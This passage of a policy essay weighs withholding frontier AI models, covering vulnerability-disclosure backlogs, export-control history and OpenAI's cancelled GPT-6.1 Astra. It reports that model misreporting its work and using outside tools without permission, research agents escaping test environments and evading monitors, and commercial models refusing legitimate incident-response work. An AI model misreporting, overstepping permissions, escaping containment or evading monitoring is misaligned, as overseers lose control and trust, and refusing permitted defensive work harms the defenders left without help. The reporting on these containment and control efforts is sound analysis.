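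Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious.

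Anthropic had reported only 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, write a report, design a fix and test it. Several maintainers said they were badly overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The backlog had grown by the autumn. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) published new ones on 2 November. The totals cover open-source flaws of every severity found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

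| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch roughly tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

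The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them may be false alarms. Maintainers can also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing, or fix it without telling anyone. But Anthropic also removed many duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the number of distinct reports may have grown even faster than the table shows.

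Outsiders can check only part of this. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software flaws, compared Anthropic's claim of 88 published advisories with Anthropic's public ledger. Nearly three weeks after the ledger launched, VulnCheck found only 27 fixed flaws listed there. Anthropic keeps the details of a flaw private until the disclosure period ends, but publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that people can later confirm the details haven't changed. Until then, outsiders have to take most of the total on trust.

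### Patching time against the lag

Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. People who find a flaw customarily publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. A flaw patched in two weeks would become public after about two months. AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months on hacking, so a single flaw found in April should have been fixed well before an open model caught up.

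The two-week average probably makes the process look faster than it is, though. If it covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, as seems likely so early in the programme, it leaves out the slow cases. The average is also little guide to how long a flaw waits before anyone starts work on it, and that wait matters much more than the two weeks when thousands of flaws are waiting.

The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in the same week as the November totals, almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi scored within three points of Mythos 5 on one hacking test. If that test is a good guide, anyone could download a close substitute when maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. Attackers would not necessarily find the unpatched flaws, since the reports are private, but much of the work Anthropic had held its model back for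 was still undone.

A longer delay would have helped only slowly, adding about 100 open-source fixes a month at the rate since May. Some of those fixes could matter a great deal. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Still, more money and staff for maintainers would probably achieve more than another month of waiting, and Anthropic has begun funding help for them through the Alpha-Omega project.

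Companies that own their code can patch it much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Opus 4.7 was already on public sale, so a good deal of the repair work evidently didn't need the withheld model.

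Anthropic also used the delay to build safeguards for a public version. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. A week later it released that version, Fable 5. It seems more likely that the safeguards were almost ready on 2 June than that Anthropic settled for less than it had described, because testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a broad way round them.

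### Could small open models find the same flaws?

A head start is worth less if attackers already have the same ability. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells a rival system for finding flaws, argued that they had much of it. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes taking flaws that Anthropic had showcased and giving the relevant code to small, cheap models.

All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder. One open model worked out the whole problem and another came close, but a third concluded that the code was secure.

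One objection is that Fort had told the models where to look. A commenter in the thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models received hints and a description of what to look for.

False alarms are a more serious problem. When AISLE gave six of the models the *patched* FreeBSD code, they still reported a flaw in 12 of 18 attempts. Fort published this result himself after a reader raised the question. He argues that a well-designed system around the model can filter out such mistakes. This is plausible, but his company sells such systems.

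AISLE later answered the objection about hand-picked code in *System Over Model*, which describes a scanner that runs small models across a whole codebase. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, so it is hard to argue that only a model like Mythos could have found such flaws.

Attackers, however, have to turn a flaw into a working attack. The FreeBSD flaw left room for about 304 bytes, but Mythos Preview's attack needed over 1,000, so the model split it across 15 requests. None of the small models suggested this. Several suggested other ways round the limit, but Fort did not test them, and he acknowledges that his experiments don't show open models carrying out such an attack by themselves. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control in any of the Chrome tests. Anthropic's delay therefore withheld an unusual ability to build attacks, along with a much more common ability to find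 flaws.

Small models may be most useful to attackers just after maintainers publish a fix. Anyone can then compare the old and new code to see where the flaw was, which puts an attacker in much the same position as Fort's models. Users stay exposed until they install the update. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an extreme case in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Its developers corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI's agents found the flaw months later.

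### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* article, the model was better than its predecessors at doing complex tasks without human help, but worse at keeping to what the user intended. It didn't always report truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this could be dangerous.

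The danger came from the model's own behavior, so the reason to hold it back would have remained even if Moonshot had an equally capable model. Customers also had little reason to leave, because they could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra and were only missing an improvement.

OpenAI also had no deadline of the kind Anthropic faced. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out while OpenAI was still working on a replacement. Its release weakened the case for withholding a hacking tool, but another week spent correcting GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour was just as useful as before.

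OpenAI planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI says the new model follows users' directions more closely when it produces documents and spreadsheets. That is encouraging, but a model that formats a spreadsheet as asked can still enter a system it has no permission to use. The best evidence that OpenAI used the seven weeks well would be an outside test of how often each model exceeds its permissions on the same tasks.

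### Two pauses in training

OpenAI also paused training twice, though it said the second pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced the first on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach the critical threshold for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI wanted to improve how it monitored and contained its models. About a month later, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, so the August work had left gaps.

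The second pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI assigned teams of agents to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred.

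OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though a difficult route might still exist. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

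OpenAI got a good deal done in its eleven-day pause, which was short compared with any estimate of the American lead. It could work quickly because it controlled most of what needed repair, whereas Anthropic had to wait for the maintainers of hundreds of separate projects. But OpenAI also decided for itself how long to pause and whether its repairs were good enough.

### When safeguards lock out defenders

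Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder the people repairing the damage. In July, Hugging Face investigated the break-in that OpenAI later attributed to its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its team wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

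The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face later identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

*Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, describes a similar case in which a team tried to check the security of its own software with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One tool stopped early, and the other would continue only with a weaker model, so the team switched to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

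David Sacks concluded from the Hugging Face episode that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He seems to be right about reading attack logs. Blocking that work protected nobody, since GLM-5.2 could do it, and it led an American company's security team to use a Chinese model. But his argument doesn't extend to building new attacks on Chrome, which Chinese models were then much worse at.

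Hugging Face itself drew a narrower conclusion. It advised defenders to test a capable model of their own and have it ready before an attack, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

In the calculation, h is negative for defenders, so a good substitute restores most of the benefit they would otherwise lose. Near parity reduces both the protection that holding back gives against attackers and the harm it does to defenders. Hugging Face lost some time in July, and would have lost much more without an open model as good as GLM-5.2.

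A company can also loosen its safeguards for people it trusts. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual blocks. The program helps most if they have enrolled before an attack, and it doesn't help a team that refuses to send stolen credentials to an outside company. OpenAI, meanwhile, has tightened its safeguards for GPT-6.2 and warned that they may hamper some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

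## Earlier cases: encryption, satellites, satellite images and armed drones

David Sacks's argument that American models shouldn't refuse work that Chinese models will do anyway has a long history in American trade law. In 1977 Congress told the president to stop controlling exports that the Soviet bloc could freely get from other countries, a condition officials call foreign availability, unless national security required the control. The same question later came up over encryption software, satellites, satellite images and armed drones. These cases give some record of what happens when a country holds back something that others also sell.

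### The legal test

The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is Part 768 of the US export regulations (15 CFR). The bureau is the office of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. A company that wants it to lift a control has to show four things about the foreign product:

- The country in question makes the product or can get it from a third country.
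- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The quality is comparable in function, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.
- The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective. For a military rival, that means enough to meet its military needs, so that American exports would add little.

If all four hold, Commerce must lift the control unless the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, or up to 18 with an extension, while the government must negotiate with the supplier's country to cut off the foreign source. If the talks fail, the control ends.

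The law's condition about quality comes close to near parity in AI, because the comparison depends on the reason for the control. Kimi K3 would have met the condition in July 2026 if the worry had been cheap website building, but not if it had been attacks on Chrome. The law is cruder than the leakage calculation in one respect. Its only test is whether a control has become ineffective, so a control that foreign products half undo would presumably stay.

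Few claims of foreign availability have succeeded. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine. Two of the nine freed a product from control: a saw for cutting silicon wafers and a type of infrared detector. In three, Commerce decided that existing rules didn't require a licence, and in four it found no foreign availability. The finished cases took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. By the end of 1987, Commerce had found foreign availability in several more cases.

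Much of the delay came from difficulty getting evidence. Foreign companies keep details of their products private, and Commerce had only 19 people for the work. The Defense Department often disputed findings that a substitute existed but had never disputed a finding that none did. Neither department fully shared its evidence. Commerce invited Defense to read the files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted photocopies.

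The procedure then fell out of use. In 2014 SEMI, a trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, claimed that China already had good machines for plasma etching, which carves circuits into chips. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* describes the assessment that followed as the first in more than 20 years. In China, Commerce officials visited a company that made the machines and a chip factory that used one. According to the Federal Register (2015), they found that the Chinese machines met all four conditions. The finding came five months after the assessment opened, and by May the government had made the American machines eligible for a licence exception.

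SEMI had an unusual advantage because AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, worked with it on the case. Most claimants can't expect their competitors to help. They also do the work of a claim alone, while every exporter of the product benefits if it succeeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review* estimates that a claim takes 255 hours.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Office of Technology Evaluation*, lists only the etching machines case. In June 2026 the regulation still named Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries", although all three joined NATO in 2004. The shortage of findings therefore mostly shows that few companies have done the work of proving that foreign substitutes exist, and it is poor evidence that such substitutes are rare.

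The U.S. Code also states the idea more generally. It says that controls by one country on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, and that the government should limit them to specific security and foreign policy interests. This advice on when to use such controls doesn't specify how widely available an item has to be.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. Before 1996, the US government treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. It wanted intelligence agencies and the police to be able to read foreign messages. Late in 1996, the Clinton administration moved civilian encryption to the Commerce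 Department, which let companies export 56-bit software if they had a plan for products with key recovery, a built-in way for someone other than the user to get the key.

Meanwhile, foreign companies could sell whatever their own countries allowed. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research, but the 1999 survey names the products, so readers could check them.

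A count of products doesn't show how many people used them. In a 1996 study that Hoffman and colleagues summarise, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets and that customers couldn't tell how strong a product's encryption was. Some bought a foreign substitute because its label promised more than the American product's, even if the promise was false.

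The losses were heavy in a few places. Brokat, a German company that hardly existed in 1994, sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software and enough American customers to open an office in the United States. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, but it was the one feature Brokat's American competitors couldn't offer, and Brokat used it to win the banks as customers and then sell them its other products. An official advisory group that described the case in 1998 wrote that the difference in controls was a serious factor in the computer security market, but not the only one.

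The advisory group also said that American policy had damaged trust in American products. Because the US government kept pressing for key recovery, foreign governments and security companies falsely told customers that all American encryption products contained a back door for the US government, which was an effective sales pitch.

The controls did keep strong encryption out of the browsers that most people abroad used. But people who cared about secrecy could buy foreign products, as the German banks did, so the agencies presumably went on reading messages mainly from people who used whatever came with their computers. Those might have included careless criminals, and would certainly have included many harmless people, whose messages weak encryption also made easier for thieves to read. According to the 1996 study, the controls may also have discouraged American companies from improving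 the security of their ordinary software.

Part 768 exempts encryption products that came off the munitions list from any mandatory foreign availability review, even though encryption looks like an ideal candidate for such a claim, so the industry had to win the argument politically. The administration announced simpler rules in September 1999, and they took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls: a review of products before sale, reports after export, and a power to examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

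Foreign competition was one reason for the change. Another was the conclusion of a 1996 National Research Council committee, which included members from the intelligence world, that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed its disadvantages. If that was right, the controls were a mistake even where no foreign company sold anything comparable.

### Communications satellites

A 1998 law moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's munitions list. Congress acted "out of national security concerns", according to the opening of a later Senate hearing. From March 1999, companies selling television satellites abroad had to follow the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also covered fighter jets and missiles. European governments continued to treat such satellites as commercial goods.

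The American share of the market then fell steeply. The published figures differ because they cover different years and don't all measure the market in the same way:

| Source | Before | After | Part of the American share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 35% |
| The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) | 40% |
| Freethink | About 80% (late 1990s) | About 50% (2000) | 38% |

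CSIS, a Washington think tank, takes its figures from a study of satellite manufacturing. The Space Review, an online magazine, also gives the share of commercial satellite manufacturing, while Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* counts orders for communications satellites. By all three measures, American companies lost between 35% and 40% of their previous share, so the sources agree more closely than they first appear to.

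It is much harder to say how much of this the export rules caused. The Space Review argues that they played a significant part but were not the only cause. The trade magazine Via Satellite wrote in 2000 that it might be impossible to separate the causes, though buyers clearly believed that European satellites were easier to get. Lewis, writing for CSIS in 2008, describes other changes in the business. More countries had learned to build and run satellites, and by 1999 the commercial market was about twice the size of the government and military market.

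How much of the loss the rule caused depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. In the CSIS figures, the American share fell by 22 points, from 63% to 41%. The rule accounts for 14 of those points if new competitors alone would have reduced the share to 55%, but only four if they would have reduced it to 45%.

The timing is some evidence for a large effect. Slow growth in foreign skill would have reduced the American share over several years, but according to Freethink, the share dropped at once in 2000 and never recovered. Companies order so few communications satellites each year that a handful of contracts could cause such a drop by chance, though chance is a weaker explanation for why the share stayed down.

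The best evidence comes from Chinese buyers, who worried Congress most. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules since those rules changed; Chinese operators bought European ones instead. The rules kept American satellites from China, but they also moved those sales to Europe. If the European satellites were as useful to China's armed forces, the rules protected very little.

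European companies also began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American parts so that the American rules would not apply. This spread the loss from American satellite makers to American component suppliers. The rules had helped to create the substitutes that made them ineffective. According to the study that CSIS cites, they encouraged other countries, many of them American allies, to build space industries that then sold worldwide.

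Getting rid of the rule took far longer than making it, 15 years in all by Freethink's count. In May 2011, officials from the State and Defense departments reported a preliminary finding that commercial communications satellites could come off the munitions list, under certain conditions, without threatening national security (Via Satellite, *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011). Their full report followed in April 2012, and Congress then repealed the 1999 rule (Office of Space Commerce). The officials' finding doesn't prove that the rule was useless in 1999, when foreign satellites may have been further behind.

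### Satellite images

Congress tried to build the foreign comparison into the rule on satellite images of Israel. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which dates from the mid-1990s, an American company may sell these images only if they are no more detailed than images available from other commercial sources. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses American imaging satellites, set the limit at 2 metres, which NOAA (2021) dates to 1998. At that resolution, each pixel covers a square two metres across, so a family car fills about two pixels.

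At first this worked, because American companies dominated the market and a law that bound only them affected what everyone could see. *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, a peer-reviewed study by the Oxford archaeologists Zerbini and Fradley, dates the change to 2012, when foreign companies, including Airbus in France, began selling much sharper images. NOAA reviewed the American limit in 2018 and left it at 2 metres.

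Part of the explanation seems to be that few people understood the rule. The University of Oxford's *Scientists call for ‘open skies’ imagery over Israel and Palestine* says that most assumed it was fixed censorship, though Congress had meant it to change with what was available on the foreign market. NOAA's standard of proof may also have added to the delay. Ground Based Space Matters' *NOAA's Findings on Satellite Imagery of Israel* (2020) reports that the agency eventually found sharper images were "readily and consistently available" from foreign companies, a much higher standard than being on sale somewhere.

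On 25 June 2020, NOAA announced that it was relaxing the resolution limit on satellite images. According to Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, the limit went from 2 metres per pixel to 0.4, so an image can now have 25 times as many pixels for the same area, with about 50 covering a family car.

The limit can have done little to protect Israel during those eight years, because anyone planning an attack could buy images from Airbus. It did hinder archaeologists, who use satellite images to monitor endangered sites. It is unclear how many paying customers American companies lost, and there is no market-share figure to compare with the one for satellites.

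In 2020 NOAA extended the same principle to its licences in general. Its new rule, 15 CFR Part 960, puts each satellite system in one of three tiers according to who else sells comparable images. If sources outside NOAA's control, such as foreign companies, already offer substantially the same images, the operator faces the lightest conditions. If only other American licensees do, the government can also order the operator to limit its operations temporarily, for example during a crisis. An operator whose images nobody else can match may face extra temporary conditions.

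This rule is probably the neatest legal answer to the problem of foreign substitutes. The regulator has to look at the foreign market before it sets the terms, so the licence holder doesn't have to petition for relief as SEMI did. The rule works well for images because a picture of an airbase is about equally dangerous whoever sells it. It would need an extra step for products whose safeguards vary by seller.

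### Armed drones

In 1987 the United States and several allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles. Its strictest limits apply to Category I systems, which DroneXL's *China is a major exporter of armed drones* (2020) describes as those that can carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km. The negotiators had missiles in mind, but the limits also covered large drones, and for years the United States sold armed drones to almost nobody.

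China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. According to the Majalla version of *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, China claims that the drones it exports fall just below the regime's Category I limits, and says it follows the guidelines anyway. Few buyers of its drones have been democracies.

Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011. Between 2011 and 2019, another 18 countries obtained them, and 11 of those bought from China. The United States sold them to one country in the same period.

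These figures show that American restraint didn't stop the spread, but they don't show that the United States lost 11 customers. Binder (2021), in *The Drone Dealer*, reports that China's buyers ranged from Turkmenistan, which he calls a pariah state, to Iraq, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, all close American defence partners. Some of these partners would likely have bought American drones if they could, but an American government would probably have refused Turkmenistan under almost any policy. The numbers are also fairly small. Perry World House's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries in a decade, or about 14 each.

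People also disagree about what the restraint achieved. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that it did not significantly slow the spread of drones, because buyers could go to China or Israel, and that the United States lost a chance to shape how others used them. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones*, written before India joined the missile regime in 2016, reports no rampant spread and notes that very few countries had built advanced armed drones themselves. Both can be right, because the second counts makers and the first counts buyers, who need only one willing seller.

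Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) found in *Who's prone to drone?*, a peer-reviewed study of the years 1994 to 2019, that both security threats, such as terrorism, and the type of government influenced whether countries sought armed drones. So the buyers had their own reasons for wanting drones, and Chinese supply made the drones easier to get.

Of the four cases, armed drones come closest to showing that holding back can make the world more dangerous. When the United States sells a weapon, it requires the buyer to obey international law and further American conditions, and it can stop supplying spare parts and ammunition if the buyer doesn't. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reports that China sets no such conditions. A drone that Egypt buys from China could therefore do more harm than the same drone bought from the United States. This holds only if the United States would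 have cut off an ally that broke the conditions. The comparison also leaves out countries that might have had no armed drones if China had also refused to sell.

The United States has loosened its rule on drone exports but has not ended it. The title of Penn Today's *A New U.S. Policy Makes It (Somewhat) Easier to Export Drones* describes the extent of the change roughly correctly.

### What carries over to AI models

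The four cases look like this next to each other:

| | How good the foreign substitute was | What the control still prevented | What American sellers lost | Time from substitute to looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Comparable on average | Strong encryption in ordinary browsers abroad | Little overall, a lot in internet banking | About 7 years, counting from the first surveys in 1993 |
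| Satellites | Good enough for Chinese operators | Chinese purchases of American satellites | Over a third of their market share, partly because of the rule | About 15 years |
| Images of Israel | Sharper than the American limit from 2012 | Very little after 2012 | Unknown | 8 years |
| Armed drones | Good enough for 11 countries | Sales of American drones to most buyers | Some sales to partners | Only partly loosened |

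The last column is the most worrying for AI because it shows that governments took years to notice that a control had stopped working, or to act once they had noticed. Those delays were harmful but survivable when a product stayed current for a decade. AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Commerce has five months to publish a foreign availability finding after an assessment opens, and in the 1980s it took 16 months. By the time officials had certified a Chinese model as comparable, the American laboratory would probably have replaced the model used for the comparison.

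Some of the causes of delay are weaker for AI. Commerce had to send people to China to look at an etching machine, while AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch without having to travel. But testing caused only part of the delay in the 1980s, and two government departments could still disagree for a year about what an AI test result means. A restriction that expired after a few months unless renewed would avoid much of this delay.

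Quantity is also less of a limit for open-weight models than for drones or satellites. China needed factories to deliver 220 drones, and a European satellite company can build only so many satellites a year. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so an open-weight model would easily meet the quantity condition in Part 768 where the concern is misuse. The condition could still matter for a closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max, if Alibaba lacked the chips to serve everyone who wanted to leave an American supplier.

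Encryption is the closest of these earlier cases because, like AI models, software can be copied freely. Hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale, many of them good, but American software still dominated because most people used what they already had. This is slightly reassuring about market share, since not everyone will use a model just because they can download it. It is less reassuring about safety, because the people with the most to hide had the strongest reason to look for something better.

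In 1991 a National Academies panel warned in *Finding Common Ground* that trying to control inherently uncontrollable products damages American competitiveness, wastes government resources and makes people take export controls less seriously. The warning applies to open weights once they are public, but not to a closed model like Claude, which is easier to control than any satellite as long as nobody steals the weights.

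A company that hosts its model, as Anthropic does, can also cut off a customer at once. A country that has sold a drone can withhold spare parts, but that may take months to have any effect. The argument for selling drones with conditions attached is therefore stronger for hosted AI than it was for drones. If customers will otherwise use a foreign model with no safeguards, it may be safer to give them a supervised American one. This argument supports releasing a model behind good safeguards, but not publishing its weights.

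AI customers can also switch back quickly. Claude Fable 5 recovered its daily use on Vercel's gateway as soon as it returned, whereas an operator that has bought a European satellite will not replace it a month later because the American rules have improved. A short restriction on AI should therefore cause a smaller permanent loss of market share than the satellite rule did. Repeated restrictions could do more lasting damage. European companies paid to design American parts out of their "ITAR-free" satellites because they expected the rules to last, and a company that has lost access to Claude twice might design its products so that they never depend on an American model again.

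The satellite and encryption rules bound every American company, so a foreign buyer who wanted to avoid them had to buy from a non-American one, but when Anthropic alone pauses, its customers can go to OpenAI. The satellite figures are therefore a better guide to the effects of a national rule, such as the restrictions of June 2026, than to the effects of Anthropic's pause in November. Even for a national rule they are not a close match, because an export control doesn't affect domestic customers, while a company that delays a release keeps the model from them too.

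Finally, the old controls sent customers to foreign competitors while depriving them of almost nothing. European engineers did not need to buy an American satellite to build their own, and every order from China helped to pay for the next design. A Chinese AI laboratory also gains customers when an American model is held back, but it loses the chance to train on that model's answers, a practice known as distillation. The better the new defences against distillation work, the smaller that loss is and the more relevant the satellite industry's experience becomes.

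## Whether restraint costs standing or earns it, and whether rivals respond

When a country holds back a satellite or an AI model, analysts can try to estimate the lost orders. Lost status is harder to measure because it depends on what other people believe. In *Status in World Politics* (2014), T. V. Paul, Deborah Larson and William Wohlforth define status as collective beliefs about where a state ranks on things people value, such as wealth, military strength or culture. A country could have the world's best model and gain no status from it if nobody abroad knew the model existed.

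### Achievement and good conduct

Countries can gain status through visible achievement. Lilach Gilady argues in *The Price of Prestige* (2018) that states buy some things partly *because* they are expensive, much as people buy luxury goods. Her examples include space programmes and weapons that the buyer can't afford to maintain. Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon make a related argument about the Apollo programme in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean* (2018). After the Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, American leaders feared that other countries would start to doubt American leadership. The United States then spent about $25 billion to go to the Moon.

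A country can also seek admiration for how it behaves. *Status Seekers* (Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, 2010) describes states that cannot beat the leader on its own terms and try to excel at something else, such as promoting new international norms. This works only if other countries, especially those at the top, agree that excelling in that area deserves respect. *Moral authority and status in International Relations* (Wohlforth, Benjamin de Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) examines small and middle powers that seek standing as "good states" by supporting the international order.

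A developer can gain prestige from a model it withholds by showing what the model can do without selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Saying that a model is too dangerous to sell is also a boast, and people who can't test the model have to decide how much of the claim to believe.

It is harder to earn credit for good conduct. People abroad have to believe that the developer had a good model, gave something up by withholding it, and did so partly for their benefit. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, which looked more like quality control than sacrifice. Any credit may also go to the company rather than the country. Trump has dismissed the safety warnings, so a foreign government that admires Anthropic's pause has little reason to admire the United States for it.

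The effect on standing also depends on who goes without the model. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says the main conversation he heard at the Munich Security Conference was about Europe's dependence on American technology and what would happen if the United States cut Europeans off. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 did cut them off, and it was written to cover only foreign nationals. Restraint that applies to everyone can pass for good conduct, but restraint that applies only to foreigners looks like a country using its advantage against them and probably lowers its standing, even when the safety reason is sincere.

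### Osgood's proposal

Restraint that impresses onlookers doesn't necessarily make a rival hold back too. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to persuade a rival to show restraint in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), when the United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little.

Under Osgood's method, one country announces a small conciliatory step, says it is meant to reduce tension, and invites its rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. It then takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has agreed to anything. The step should be easy to check and must leave the country able to defend itself. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the country resists firmly, but only enough to undo the gain, and then resumes its offers. Osgood wanted a series of steps because he expected the rival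 to suspect a trick at first.

Osgood's plan requires no trust at the start, because the early steps are too small for betrayal to do much damage. Three later decisions show how well similar approaches work, although none followed his plan exactly.

### Germ weapons, nuclear tests and satellites

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence. He also backed the aims of a British draft treaty to ban them worldwide. His advisers thought that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, but that weaker countries might find them cheap and attractive. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it.

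The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed the programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better.

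Nixon's decision still looks sensible. The United States gave up weapons it didn't need, and Soviet cheating didn't make them any more useful. But the treaty made the world look safer than it was.

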